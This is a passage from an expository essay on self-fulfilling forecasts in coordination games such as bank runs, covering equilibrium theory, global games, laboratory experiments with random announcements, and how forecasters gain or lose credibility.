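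Dybvig (2022), in *Multiple Equilibria*, recalls that economists used to consider a model with more than one equilibrium defective. Introductory courses taught that such a model could not be used for prediction. That complaint is reasonable for an outside observer like the newsletter, but it applies less to a forecaster who can tell people which equilibrium to expect.

Dybvig's example of a coordination game is two people who have to meet in New York but have not agreed where. Both could go to Grand Central, or both to the Empire State Building, and neither would want to change plans alone. A stranger who secretly predicts that they will meet at Grand Central may well be wrong. But if a mutual friend tells them both, in each other's hearing, that they will meet there, they probably will. If the friend had named the Empire State Building instead, that forecast could also have come true.

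Any of several forecasts could come true when people want to coordinate, but this can also happen when nobody cares what others do. Suppose people are indifferent between two films and watch whichever one a well-known critic predicts will be more popular. Either prediction would come true, although no viewer benefits from being in the majority.

### What even a trusted announcer cannot make true

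When everyone in the bank game hears the forecast, a prediction that 70 of the 100 depositors will withdraw is wrong, even if the forecaster names all 70. The bank would fail if those 70 withdrew, so the other 30 would do better to withdraw as well. A forecast that names 40 people is also wrong, because the bank would survive 40 withdrawals and those 40 would do better to stay. Of the 101 possible forecasts, from 0 to 100 withdrawals, only 0 and 100 remain accurate once everyone has heard the forecast and worked out their best response.

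Robert Aumann's 1974 concept of correlated equilibrium expresses this limit in general form. *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'* (Forges and Ray, 2024) explains the concept with a mediator. The mediator chooses a combination of actions according to known probabilities, then privately recommends to each person their part. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying while the others obey. People who pursue their own interests and know how the mediator chooses will not carry out a plan that fails this condition.

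Even a forecaster whom everyone trusts can't make every forecast come true. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets nothing. If a forecaster whom both players trust announces that they will cooperate, each sees a chance to get 6 instead of 2, and both defect. The only accurate forecast is that both will defect.

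A forecaster who speaks to people separately can sometimes make more patterns of behaviour come true than one who speaks to everyone at once. In Aumann's version of the game of chicken, two players get 6 each if both yield and nothing if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. A mediator chooses with equal probability among three outcomes: both yield, only the first yields, or only the second yields. The mediator then tells each player only their own instruction.

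A player told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or not. Yielding earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and refusing earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so the player obeys. A player told not to yield knows that the other will yield, so the player obeys and gets 7. Each player averages 5 over the three outcomes, and no lottery over the game's ordinary equilibria gives both players as much. But if the mediator announced publicly that both would yield, each would refuse, hoping to get 7, and the announcement would be false. When everyone hears the same announcement and nothing else, it can come true only if the behaviour it predicts is itself an equilibrium.

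People who commit to following a recommendation before they hear it may also accept plans that they would otherwise reject. Forges and Ray reproduce a game in which a mediator chooses among three outcomes that pay one player 3, 7 and 2. The plan fails if the player can respond to each recommendation, because when the outcome would pay 2, the player can get 4 by switching actions. But if the player must decide in advance whether to be bound by the mediator, accepting pays 4 on average, while choosing alone pays at most 8/3. A forecaster whose audience has delegated its decisions can therefore choose among more outcomes than one whose audience considers each forecast as it arrives.

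### Coordinating on sunspots

A signal can select an equilibrium even if it has nothing to do with the bank. In *Do Sunspots Matter?*, Cass and Shell (1983) call random events extrinsic, or "sunspots", if they have no effect on an economy's fundamentals, such as people's preferences and the goods they start with. Sunspots matter if they change the goods that somebody ends up with.

In Cass and Shell's model, one generation can buy insurance against sunspots in advance, and another is born only after the sunspots have appeared. Sunspots would not matter if everyone could trade in advance and agreed on the probabilities, but they may matter because the younger generation cannot. In the simplest examples, sunspots randomly select among equilibria that would exist without them. Cass and Shell also construct an economy that has only one equilibrium without sunspots but at least one more in which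 sunspots matter. A random public event can therefore sometimes add possible outcomes as well as determine which existing one occurs.

Dybvig uses sunspots to explain why anyone would put money in a bank that might suffer a run. If depositors run only when sunspots are exceptionally large, and this is rare, a deposit can still be worthwhile. But the depositors must all see the same sunspots and connect them with running in the same way. The usual theory of equilibrium doesn't explain how people know which equilibrium everyone else has in mind, which Dybvig considers a weakness.

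Depositors can coordinate on a forecast that "the bank will fail" more easily than on sunspots because the forecast names the outcome. With sunspots, they would need a shared convention connecting large ones with a run. A forecaster who chose between "fail" and "survive" by tossing a coin could be right every time if everyone heard the forecast and expected others to follow it. Laboratory experiments can test whether people really do coordinate on arbitrary signals.

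The outcomes are more varied if people observe slightly different signals. In *Noisy Sunspots and Bank Runs*, each depositor sees the sunspot with some private error. If the errors are small enough, some deposit contracts allow a full run, a partial run or no run, depending on the signals. In the simple economy of *Correlated equilibria and sunspots* (1987), sunspots lead to new outcomes only if people observe them differently. Likewise, depositors who read conflicting press accounts of a forecast might behave in ways that no single public announcement could cause.

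### Public messages about the bank's strength

Economists have also studied public messages about underlying conditions, such as how large a run a bank could withstand. These messages differ from forecasts of the outcome, and they can change the number of equilibria.

Let θ be the bank's strength, the share of depositors whose withdrawals it can withstand. In the game above, everyone knows that θ is 60%. In a global game, people instead observe θ with some error. Morris and Shin (2000) explain in *Global Games* that such games often have only one equilibrium when people gain from acting alike.

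Suppose each depositor has only a private estimate of the bank's strength, θ, with a very small error, and withdraws if that estimate is below some cutoff. A depositor whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff doesn't know how it ranks among the others, and so regards every share of withdrawals from 0% to 100% as equally likely. For this depositor, the chance that withdrawals exceed θ is 1 − θ. They are indifferent between staying and withdrawing when this chance is 1/6, so the cutoff is at θ = 5/6. Banks with a strength below about 83% fail, and stronger ones survive.

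A bank with a strength of 60% therefore fails, although it had two equilibria when everyone knew its strength exactly. A public announcement that contains no information about the bank cannot prevent the failure. The equilibrium is what remains after repeatedly eliminating actions that could not be anyone's best choice, and an uninformative announcement doesn't make any of those actions better.

An informative public message can restore the other equilibria. Let αx be the precision of each private estimate and αz the precision of the public message, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, build on Morris and Shin's work and show that there is a single equilibrium for every possible public message if and only if

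αz/√αx ≤ √(2π) ≈ 2.51.

If the private precision is 4, its square root is 2, so the public precision can be at most about 5.0 to guarantee a single equilibrium. If the public message about the bank's strength is more precise than that, more than one equilibrium is possible for at least some values of the message.

The condition comes from an equation for θ*, the strength below which the bank fails:

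Φ⁻¹(θ*) − (αz/√αx)θ* = a constant,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the constant depends on the payoffs and the public message. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is never less than √(2π). If αz/√αx is no greater than this, the left side always rises with θ*, and it can equal the constant only once. If the ratio is greater, the left side falls over part of its range and can equal the constant three times. The slope condition for a single accurate forecast works in much the same way.

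For example, suppose a public report puts the bank's strength at 86%, private estimates have a precision of 4, and the payoffs are those of the bank game. If the report has a precision of 4, there is one equilibrium, in which the bank fails if its true strength is below about 94%. If the report has a precision of 10, there are three equilibria, and the strength below which the bank fails is about 0.7% in the first, 50% in the second and 99% in the third. A bank with a true strength of 60% fails in the third equilibrium and survives in the other two.

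Private estimates differ from person to person, so people who rely on them find it hard to predict what others will do. A precise public report makes others easier to predict. Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, finds that if the variance of private estimates falls to a hundredth of its former level, the variance of the public report has to fall to less than about a tenth of its former level for multiple equilibria to return.

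Better private information therefore makes a single equilibrium more likely if public information stays the same. Angeletos and Werning argue that public information usually improves too, because market prices collect what traders privately know. In their model, halving the private errors cuts the error in the price to a quarter, and there are multiple equilibria whenever private errors are small enough. They cite Argentina's 2001–2002 crisis. Bank deposits and the peso's forward rate deteriorated throughout 2001, and the media reported this widely.

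Angeletos and Werning obtain similar results when people observe a noisy signal of how many others are attacking a currency or withdrawing from a bank. Such a signal is closer to a forecast of the outcome, though it measures what people are actually doing, and nobody chooses its value.

A forecast of failure can act as both kinds of message. A forecast from an examiner who has seen the bank's accounts is evidence that the bank is weak, while one from someone with no special knowledge only gives depositors something to coordinate on. The limit of 5.0 applies to the precision of evidence about the bank's strength, so it doesn't show how many readers, or how much trust, a forecaster without such evidence needs to make a prediction of failure come true.

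### Announcing to part of the public

Cornand and Heinemann (2008), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, study what happens when only a share P of people receive a public signal. Each person wants their action to be close to the true state of the economy and also close to what others do. Everyone has a private signal of precision β, the public signal has precision α, and r measures how much people care about matching others. Those who receive the public signal give it a weight of

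α/(α + β(1 − rP)).

Suppose people's private signals are as precise as the public signal, and the weight they put on matching others' actions is r = 0.8. If hardly anyone else receives the public signal, a recipient gives it a weight of 50%, as its precision alone would justify. The weight rises to 62.5% if half of the people receive it and to 83% if everyone does, because recipients expect more people to react to it.

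In this model, credibility therefore rises with reach. Expanding the audience from half of the population to all of it raises the signal's average weight in the population from 31% to 83%, because more people receive the signal and each relies on it more. If each recipient's reliance had stayed the same, the average would have risen to only 62.5%. A forecaster's influence can thus grow faster than its audience, provided that readers know how large the audience is. The model still has only one equilibrium at every level of publicity.

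Cornand and Heinemann conclude that a central bank should make its information as precise as it can, but should sometimes give it to only part of the public. Recipients still benefit from the information, and they are less likely to overreact to it if they think others don't have it. Full publicity is best when the information is precise enough. A central bank can limit publicity by giving a speech or briefing a few journalists, though it has to allow for the news spreading further.

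Limiting publicity can also prevent a forecast from being accurate. In the bank game, "the bank will fail" cannot be accurate if at most 61 people learn of it and the others stay. It also cannot be accurate if a larger group receives the forecast in separate letters, as long as the recipients don't find out how many letters were sent.

### Whether a rational audience would listen

If a forecaster knows nothing about the bank, its announcement contains no information about the bank's assets. People who know that the forecaster could have announced either outcome and been right might therefore seem to have no reason to pay attention, and if they ignored the forecast, the forecaster would lose its influence.

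But depositors also need to know what other depositors will do. Suppose 80 depositors see the forecast together, and each expects the other 79 to withdraw. A depositor who follows the forecast and withdraws gets 1, while one who ignores it because it is arbitrary gets nothing. Withdrawing can therefore be each depositor's best choice even if they all know that the forecaster tossed a coin. Similarly, Levmore's factory owner need only expect others to believe the Federal Reserve. Economists have modelled credit ratings in a similar way.

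Ignoring the forecast can be an equilibrium too. If each reader expects the other 79 to stay whatever the forecaster announces, staying is the best reply. Rationality alone doesn't determine whether people listen, so a forecaster needs an audience whose members already expect one another to listen. People may form this expectation by watching others follow earlier forecasts. A record of correct forecasts may also help, even if they were correct only because people followed them.

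The objection is right when each person's best action doesn't depend on what others do. Diamond and Dybvig recommend deposit insurance because it creates this condition. If an insurer guaranteed 1.2 to everyone who stayed, even if the bank failed, staying would always be better than withdrawing. Nobody would run, the insurer would pay nothing, and the forecast "the bank will fail" would be false even if all 100 depositors heard it together.

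## Laboratory tests of announcements in coordination games

Theory doesn't settle whether people will follow an announcement they know is arbitrary, because following it and ignoring it can both be equilibria. Experimenters can test this by having people play a coordination game, paying them according to the outcome, and making an announcement that contains no information. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a forecast caused an event or was only correct about it. In the laboratory, a computer can pick the forecast at random, so any consistent difference in behaviour after different forecasts must be caused by the forecasts.

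### Suggestions from an arbiter

Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992), in *Credible assignments in coordination games*, studied games with several equilibria, where an outside arbiter suggested one but couldn't enforce it. Players tended to follow the suggestion when the equilibria paid the same. They were much less willing to follow it when another equilibrium paid both players more, or when it gave them unequal payoffs and another equilibrium gave them equal ones. In the New York example, two people may go to Grand Central because a friend tells them to, but they are much less likely to if both know they can get a free lunch at the Empire State Building.

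A suggestion can be very effective when it points to the outcome that everyone prefers. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* used a game with two equilibria, one that paid more and one that was less risky. Most players failed to reach the higher-paying equilibrium without a suggestion, and most reached it with one. The suggestion worked equally well whether it was common knowledge or only "almost common knowledge". A small doubt about what others have heard may matter little if they have good reason to choose the same action anyway.

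Suggestions are less effective when each player is tempted to let the others contribute. In *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games* (2005), players repeatedly decided how much to contribute to a common fund, and a non-binding message told everyone what to do. It was difficult to get groups of four to follow a message that asked for the best outcome with equal contributions. Players in the prisoner's dilemma face the same temptation, although repetition can make cooperation easier to sustain.

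### Price forecasts in a market

Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, tested announcements worded as price forecasts. Each market had five buyers and five sellers and could reach equilibrium at either a high or a low price. Some traders earned more at the high price and others at the low one. The announcements contained no information about the goods or their value to the traders.

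The forecasts always influenced prices in a call market, where traders submit bids and offers without seeing one another's, but only occasionally in a double auction, where they can see them. Duffy and Fisher attribute this difference to how fast information flows. A trader who can watch the bidding learns directly what others are willing to pay and needs a forecast less. Similarly, depositors who can see whether a queue is forming outside their bank may give less weight to a prediction of one.

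Traders also had to interpret the announcement the same way, which is easier with a price forecast than with an abstract symbol. In an earlier experiment, Marimon, Spear and Sunder (1993) used a blinking square on participants' screens. During training, the square blinked in step with real changes in market conditions. When those changes stopped, the square continued to affect prices but didn't produce lasting coordination.

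Duffy and Fisher also trained their participants to connect the announcements with outcomes. Their experiment therefore can't show whether people would follow a random forecast without having seen such forecasts come true.

### When some players may have missed the announcement

Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017), in *The Power of Sunspots*, tested announcements without any training. They divided 288 students into groups of six. In each of 80 rounds, a computer paired up the members of each group, and each student chose a whole number from 0 to 100. Both students in a pair earned €2 if their numbers matched, and a gap of d reduced each student's earnings by d²/50 cents. Choosing the same number was an equilibrium, whatever the number. The safest choice was 50, which always earned at least €1.50 because the other number could be at most 50 away.

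Without an announcement, all six groups settled on 50. In another six groups, the computer showed both members of each pair the same randomly chosen number, either 0 or 100, which they knew had no effect on their earnings. These six groups all learned to choose the number on the screen.

Fehr and colleagues then gave each student only a 90% chance of seeing the number. Two of the six groups followed it, while the other four settled on 50. (A group counts here if at least four of its six members used the same strategy, within three points, near the end of the experiment.)

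In theory, none of the groups should have kept following the number. Suppose a student sees 100 and expects a partner to choose 100 if the partner saw it too and 50 otherwise. The best reply is the partner's average choice, 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95. If the partner reasons the same way and chooses 95, the best reply is 90.5, and so on down to 50. The arithmetic is the same as for a proportional audience with w = 0.9 and b = 50%, where only a forecast of 50% is exactly accurate.

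But choosing 95 instead of 100 earns a student only half a cent more on average, which may be too little to notice or care about. This could explain why some groups kept following the number. In this game, the announcement had less influence when some people might have missed it, but it still had some.

Fehr and colleagues found a similar pattern when each student received a separate signal. When partners' signals matched 90.5% of the time, two of six groups used them, choosing about 10 after a signal of 0 and about 90 after a signal of 100. When they matched 62.5% of the time, all six groups settled on 50. Students also had more to gain by not following their signals in that case. A student whose partner followed their signal could expect €1.25 from doing the same and €1.53 from the best reply. When signals matched 90.5% of the time, these figures were €1.81 and €1.83.

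Competing messages weakened even an announcement that everyone saw. Of twelve groups that received a public number together with private ones, only five ended up following the public number fully, and four never settled on a shared strategy. But all six groups that received two public numbers learned to choose the average, which was 50 if the numbers disagreed. Two equally prominent forecasters could therefore cancel each other out, although in the bank with 100 depositors the pessimist's forecast would have come true.

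These results come from pairs of people who had no reason to prefer one number to another, except for the risk of a mismatch. Depositors all prefer that their bank survives, so bank runs are a harder test of whether a random forecast can produce either outcome.

### Random forecasts of a bank run

Arifovic and Jiang (2019), in *Strategic uncertainty and the power of extrinsic signals*, tested whether announcements work best when people are unsure what others will do. In the experiment, 18 groups of ten people started every round with one unit of money each in a bank (Arifovic and Jiang, 2014 working paper). Anyone who withdrew received an amount r, as long as the bank could pay. The bank doubled what was left and divided it among those who waited.

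With r = 1.54, waiting paid 1.73 if two people withdrew and 0.92 if five did. If seven or more withdrew, anyone who waited got nothing. The payoffs from waiting and withdrawing were equal when three people withdrew, so about 70% had to wait to make waiting worthwhile. In general, the share who must wait is

η = R(r − 1)/(r(R − 1)),

where R is the return on money left in the bank, here 2. Arifovic and Jiang set r at 1.11, 1.54 and 1.82, which makes η about 20%, 70% and 90%. Everyone waiting and everyone withdrawing were both equilibria in all three games.

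Before each of 50 paid rounds, all ten participants saw a randomly generated forecast. In the game with r = 1.54, it predicted either that three or more people would withdraw or that three or fewer would. The other two games used similar forecasts, with thresholds of eight and one. The instructions explained that the forecasts were random and that the experimenter knew no better than the participants how many would withdraw.

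| Share who must wait | Average withdrawals after a low forecast | Average withdrawals after a high forecast | Groups that followed the forecast throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 of 6 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 8.4 | 4 of 6 |
| 90% | 8.1 | 8.8 | 0 of 6 |

When only 20% had to wait, people left their money in the bank even after a forecast of mass withdrawals. When 90% had to wait, every group ended up close to a full run, whatever the forecast. Both forecasts could repeatedly come true only in the middle game. In the four groups that followed the forecasts throughout, an average of 0.4 to 2.1 people withdrew after a low forecast and 7.8 to 8.5 after a high one.

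The outcome of the middle game was also the hardest to predict without an announcement. Arifovic, Jiang and Xu (2013) ran the same kind of game without forecasts in *Experimental evidence of bank runs as pure coordination failures*. Groups stayed close to a run when the coordination requirement was high and far from one when it was low. When the requirement was intermediate, outcomes varied between groups and depended on what had happened earlier.

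This limits what a forecaster can do even when the forecast reaches everyone. In theory, the game's equilibria allow two different accurate forecasts at all three coordination requirements, but given how people behaved, two were possible only at the middle one. An equilibrium may be so risky or unattractive that an announcement can't bring it about.

The forecasts also lost influence when they failed. In the other two groups that played the middle game, people responded to the forecasts for the first 20 to 26 rounds. But when the forecast switched to low withdrawals, too few people left their money in the bank to make it true. Both groups eventually settled into a run and ignored later forecasts.

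Before the paid rounds, participants also had six practice rounds in which Arifovic and Jiang fixed the number of withdrawals so that every forecast came true. This may have given a random forecast some credibility, but the experiment can't show how much because all 18 groups had the same practice.

### Larger crowds

The same forecasts were much less effective in a later experiment, reported in *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues, 2020). The experiment had 1,246 participants in connected laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia, and compared 18 groups of ten with 12 groups of 78 to 90. After practice rounds against computer players that mostly followed the forecasts, everyone in a group saw the same random forecast.

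None of the 12 large groups ended up following the forecasts, and only two of the 18 small ones did. When 70% had to wait, all eight large groups ended in a run. Of the 12 small groups in that game, five ended in a run, five settled on waiting and two followed the forecasts. When only half had to wait, every group settled on waiting. The theories of equilibrium selection that Arifovic and colleagues considered predicted no difference between groups of ten and groups of 80 or more.

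Six of the small groups played under almost the same conditions as the middle game in Arifovic and Jiang's experiment, with ten members each, the same payoffs, and the same 80% chance that the forecast would stay unchanged from one round to the next. None of these six groups came to follow the forecasts, compared with four of six in the earlier experiment, so the power of random forecasts in that game is less certain than the earlier result suggests. Both groups that did follow the forecasts played a version in which each new forecast was equally likely to be high or low, whatever the last one had been.

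In that version, the forecast changed in the second paid round, before people knew much about how their group behaved. About 40% of participants switched with it, in both small and large groups. In the version with more persistent forecasts, the forecast first changed in the ninth paid round, and only 25% of people in small groups and 15% in large ones switched. By then, people had better evidence of what others would do from their group's own history.

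Arifovic and colleagues suggest two reasons why group size matters. First, people may be less confident that enough others will wait in a larger group. In the game where 70% had to wait, about a fifth of people in large groups described a strategy of withdrawing at first because it was safer, while almost nobody in small groups did. Second, one person's choice changes the share of withdrawals by ten percentage points in a group of ten, but by just over one point in a group of 85. If withdrawals are close to the 30% threshold, a single person who decides to wait can bring withdrawals in a small group below it and show the others that waiting might work.

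The forecasts reached everyone in both small and large groups, but equal reach evidently doesn't guarantee equal influence. Results from pairs or groups of ten may not apply to a bank with thousands of depositors. However, participants knew that these forecasts were random. A large crowd might respond more to a forecaster its members respect, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Polls and false popularity

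Opinion polls can help voters coordinate by giving them information about one another. Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*, ran elections in which a majority was split between two similar candidates and a minority supported a third. They paid participants according to who won, so everyone knew which candidates each group of voters preferred. For example, if 30% of voters prefer A, 30% prefer B and 40% prefer C, C wins when everyone votes for their favourite, even though 60% would rather have either A or B. Supporters of A and B can defeat C by uniting behind one candidate, but they have to agree on which.

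Polls before the election made the third candidate significantly less likely to win. Majority voters could see from the polls which of their two candidates was ahead and unite behind that one. The winner was usually the majority candidate listed first on the poll and the ballot, so even an arbitrary ordering helped voters choose. In series of elections with polls, the two majority candidates often took turns winning.

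In a follow-up, *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1996) found that the candidate whom a majority liked least still won occasionally, with or without polls. By the end of a series of elections, most votes within a group of voters fitted a single equilibrium, but which equilibrium it was varied between groups.

A poll also differs from a forecast because its figures come from voters, who can answer strategically, whereas a forecaster chooses what to announce. These experiments show that published expectations can help a divided majority coordinate, but they don't show whether an outsider could have made either candidate win by predicting that candidate's victory.

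In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran an online music market in which 12,207 participants listened to songs by unknown bands and downloaded those they liked. Participants could see a popularity figure for each song. The researchers inverted the true figures, so that successful songs appeared unpopular and unsuccessful ones popular.

For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the very best songs eventually regained their popularity, so the inverted ranking as a whole was not self-fulfilling. The inversion also weakened the relationship between a song's appeal and its popularity. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, so a false ranking can apparently discourage people from taking part in a market as well as change what they choose in it.

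Van de Rijt's *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. Many people choose whatever is most popular, but a substantial number choose what they think is best. This second group makes the better option more popular, which leads more people to choose it, until it regains the lead. The proportional audience drifts back in a similar way when w is below 1.

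The music market isn't strictly a coordination game, because nobody earns more by downloading the same song as others. Participants also didn't know that the figures were false. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to misleading evidence of quality, whereas participants in the bank-run experiments knew that the message contained no evidence.

### Reach, credibility and common knowledge in the experiments

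Several of these experiments compared an announcement with no announcement, that is, a reach of 100% with a reach of zero. Only Fehr and colleagues tested a value in between, by giving each student a 90% chance of seeing the number. This also removed common knowledge, so their result can't separate the effect of a smaller audience from that of doubt about what others had seen. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* varied common knowledge more directly and found no effect, but the suggested outcome paid everyone more.

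The other experiments varied the situation rather than reach or common knowledge. Van Huyck and colleagues changed what players would give up by following the arbiter, and Duffy and Fisher changed how much of one another's bids traders could see. Arifovic and Jiang varied how many people had to wait to make waiting profitable, and Arifovic and colleagues varied the size of the group. Forsythe and colleagues varied whether voters had polls and a shared history, while Salganik and Watts varied whether the popularity figures were true.

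These experiments measured how many people acted on an announcement, but none varied the announcer's credibility, for example by comparing a forecaster with a good record to one with a poor record. They also didn't raise reach step by step from a few per cent to everyone, which would be the most direct way to test whether a wider audience gives a forecaster more forecasts that would come true if announced. Experimenters could do this with the middle bank-run game by showing the forecast to one, three, five, seven or all ten depositors, telling everyone how many had seen it, and checking at which audience sizes both forecasts come true.

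## How forecasters gain and lose credibility when their forecasts shape events

In a 1971 budget message, President Nixon counted on an optimistic economic forecast becoming "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Merton later remarked that public figures' prophecies usually fulfil themselves only once the prophet has gained widespread credibility. A forecaster's credibility depends partly on whether earlier forecasts came true, which an influential forecaster can affect.

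People who trust a forecaster act on the forecasts, which raises the influence weight w. A more influential forecaster can make more forecasts come true, and people who see these successes trust the forecaster more. The sociologist Richard Henshel called this a "prestige loop". *Social Predictions, Institutional Design and Prestige Loops* (Aligica, 2009) explains that it was the key concept in Henshel's work on social prediction.

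Henshel applied the idea to election polls. A poll that shows a candidate ahead may first attract donors, volunteers and prominent supporters, whose help then wins votes. If a pollster's forecasts often have this effect, they become more accurate, the pollster gains credibility, and later polls affect elections even more.

In *Do self-fulfilling prophecies improve or degrade predictive accuracy?*, Henshel (1993) argued that sociology and economics can answer the title question differently and both be right. The model used here allows both answers because influence can improve a forecaster's accuracy if the audience moves towards the forecast and reduce it if the audience moves away.

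Jussim concludes that self-fulfilling prophecies in classrooms weaken over time instead of building up. But this evidence concerns teachers' expectations of their pupils, and a teacher doesn't usually gain a wider audience by being right about a pupil.

### Ten correct forecasts

Suppose an audience thinks there is a 10% chance that a forecaster is skilled. A skilled forecaster is right 90% of the time, and an unskilled one 50% of the time. A skilled forecaster is therefore 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely to be right, so each correct forecast multiplies the odds of skill by 1.8. The odds start at 1 to 9, rise to about 2.1 to 1 (a 68% probability) after five correct forecasts in a row, and reach about 40 to 1 (97.5%) after ten.

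Now suppose the forecaster has no skill but enough influence to make every forecast come true. After ten forecasts, an audience that ignores this influence will still be 97.5% sure that the forecaster is skilled. If the audience allows for the influence, it will stay 10% sure that the forecaster is skilled, because an unskilled forecaster would also have been right all ten times.

An audience may also think that influence explains only some of the successes. Suppose it believes that influence makes 80% of the forecasts come true and that skill affects only the rest. It then expects a skilled forecaster to be right 98% of the time and an unskilled one 90% of the time. Ten correct forecasts raise the probability it assigns to the forecaster being skilled from 10% to only 21%.

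A miss is as informative as before, because an unskilled forecaster is still five times as likely to miss as a skilled one (10% against 2%). An audience that accounts for the forecaster's influence needs to see about 19 correct forecasts to make up for one miss, while an audience that ignores it needs about three.

An unknown forecaster has little influence, so something else has to start the loop, and luck can be enough. Suppose 1,000 unknown forecasters, 100 of them skilled, each make five forecasts. About 59 skilled forecasters and 28 unskilled ones will be right all five times, so the audience is correct to give each of these 87 a 68% chance of being skilled.

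If all 87 now have enough influence to make their next five forecasts come true, they will all have been right ten times out of ten. An audience that ignores this influence will be 97.5% sure that each one is skilled, but the share who are skilled will still be 68%. As King and Mertens point out, self-fulfilling prophecies produce no error signals, so the audience can't identify the 28 lucky guessers from these records.

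### What a miss costs

Even a trusted forecaster will be wrong after announcing a forecast that isn't self-consistent. Suppose the S-shaped audience has b = 50%, the forecasts reach 90% of the people who decide each outcome, and the share of readers who act on a forecast equals the audience's belief in the forecaster's skill. When judging that skill, the audience ignores the forecast's influence on the outcome and counts any error above two percentage points as a miss.

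| Record | Belief in skill | w | Accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts yet | 10% | 0.09 | 50% |
| 5 hits | 68% | 0.61 | 29%, 50%, 71% |
| 10 hits | 97.5% | 0.88 | 9%, 50%, 91% |
| 10 hits, 1 miss | 89% | 0.80 | 14%, 50%, 86% |
| 10 hits, 2 misses | 61% | 0.55 | 36%, 50%, 64% |
| 10 hits, 3 misses | 24% | 0.22 | 50% |

The fifth hit takes w above ½, and the number of accurate forecasts rises from one to three. After ten hits, the forecaster can make a forecast of 9% or 91% come true, but announcing 70% leads to an outcome of 79%, which the audience counts as a miss. Belief in the forecaster's skill then falls, w drops to 0.80, and the highest accurate forecast falls from 91% to 86%.

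A forecaster who doesn't allow for the lost trust will keep missing. A forecast of 91% would have been accurate before the first miss, but it now leads to an outcome of 87%, a second miss. After w falls to 0.55, the same forecast leads to 76%, a third miss. There is then again only one forecast that would be accurate.

A forecaster can become too influential to be accurate. In the earlier example of an audience whose response drops suddenly at a forecast of ½, no accurate forecast exists once w reaches about 0.29. A forecaster with that much influence would start to miss and lose credibility until w fell back below that level. With such an audience, the loop can hold a forecaster's influence near a limit instead of letting it grow.

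### Trust that others will follow

In a coordination game, advice can fail because too few people follow it, even if the adviser was right about everything else. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports an experiment with 690 participants on how such a failure affects the adviser's later influence.

Each group had five investors and one adviser. In every round, investors could keep 7 tokens or invest them. Those who invested each earned tokens equal to the number of people investing plus the quality of the investment, a whole number from 0 to 5. At a quality of 3, for example, they earned 8 each if all five invested but only 6 each if three did. Only the adviser received a signal of the quality, which was usually right 80% of the time. The adviser then recommended investing or not investing.

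Advisers had a reason to mislead. They earned most when everyone invested, unless the quality was 0. At a quality of 1 or 2, investors couldn't gain by investing, but the adviser still gained if everyone invested.

Investors became significantly less willing to follow an adviser whose recommendation to invest had turned out badly, whether because the investment's quality was poor or because too few others had invested. When advisers made fewer recommendations to invest, more investors followed them. Most advisers were cautious and typically didn't recommend investing when it was certain to harm investors.

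In another version, a computer recommended investing whenever the signal was above 0, which would have been the adviser's best policy if investors always followed the advice. Investors earned significantly less than they did with human advisers, and the advisers earned no more. The damage to trust cancelled out whatever the advisers gained from recommending investment more often.

After 20 rounds, the advisers moved to new groups, where investors could see the advisers' records. These investors were less likely to follow advisers who had given more bad advice to their previous group, so an adviser's reputation carried over to people who had never dealt with them.

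Cooper and colleagues also tested a version in which investors saw the same signal as the adviser, so the adviser had no private information. Investors still responded strongly to the recommendations. Cooper and colleagues call an adviser's ability to convince people that others will follow "social credibility." A forecaster who predicts a bank run needs the same kind of credibility.

Forecasters can also protect their reputations by saying little. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) models an analyst who knows their own competence and chooses when to predict a future event. Earlier predictions are more credible. Any prediction lowers the analyst's reputation in the short run, and later predictions lower it more. Staying silent slowly raises it. The analyst's reputation can therefore change before anyone knows whether a prediction was right.

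### Market gurus who mislead

A forecaster with a good reputation can also profit by deceiving people. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, modelled insiders and market gurus with private information about an asset. In Gelsomini's summary of the model, such a person can make a false announcement and trade on the resulting mispricing. For example, a guru who expects a share to fall might announce that it will rise, then sell to people who believe the announcement.

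A guru risks losing credibility with each lie. But a guru's private information is imperfect, so the public can't easily distinguish lies from honest mistakes. Benabou and Laroque show that an opportunistic guru can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

Suppose an honest guru's information is right 80% of the time. A dishonest guru has the same information but announces the opposite in one tip out of ten, so the dishonest guru's tips are right 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of the time. Over 100 tips, the honest guru would average 80 hits and the dishonest one 74, but the honest guru would still have about a 9% chance of scoring 74 or fewer. If the information were perfect, a single lie would expose the dishonest guru.

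Followers might even count a guru's lie as a correct prediction. If they judge a tip by the next day's price, their own buying may have made it come true, and the later fall in price won't affect the guru's record. Benabou and Laroque conclude that regulators may need to restrict trading by insiders when truthfulness is hard to verify.

### Experiments with an AI predictor

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies, with 1,305 participants, that tested whether people change their behaviour when they think an AI has predicted it. The studies used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice.

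Participants could take two boxes or only box B. Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted both. Participants knew these rules but not the prediction, which they could no longer change.

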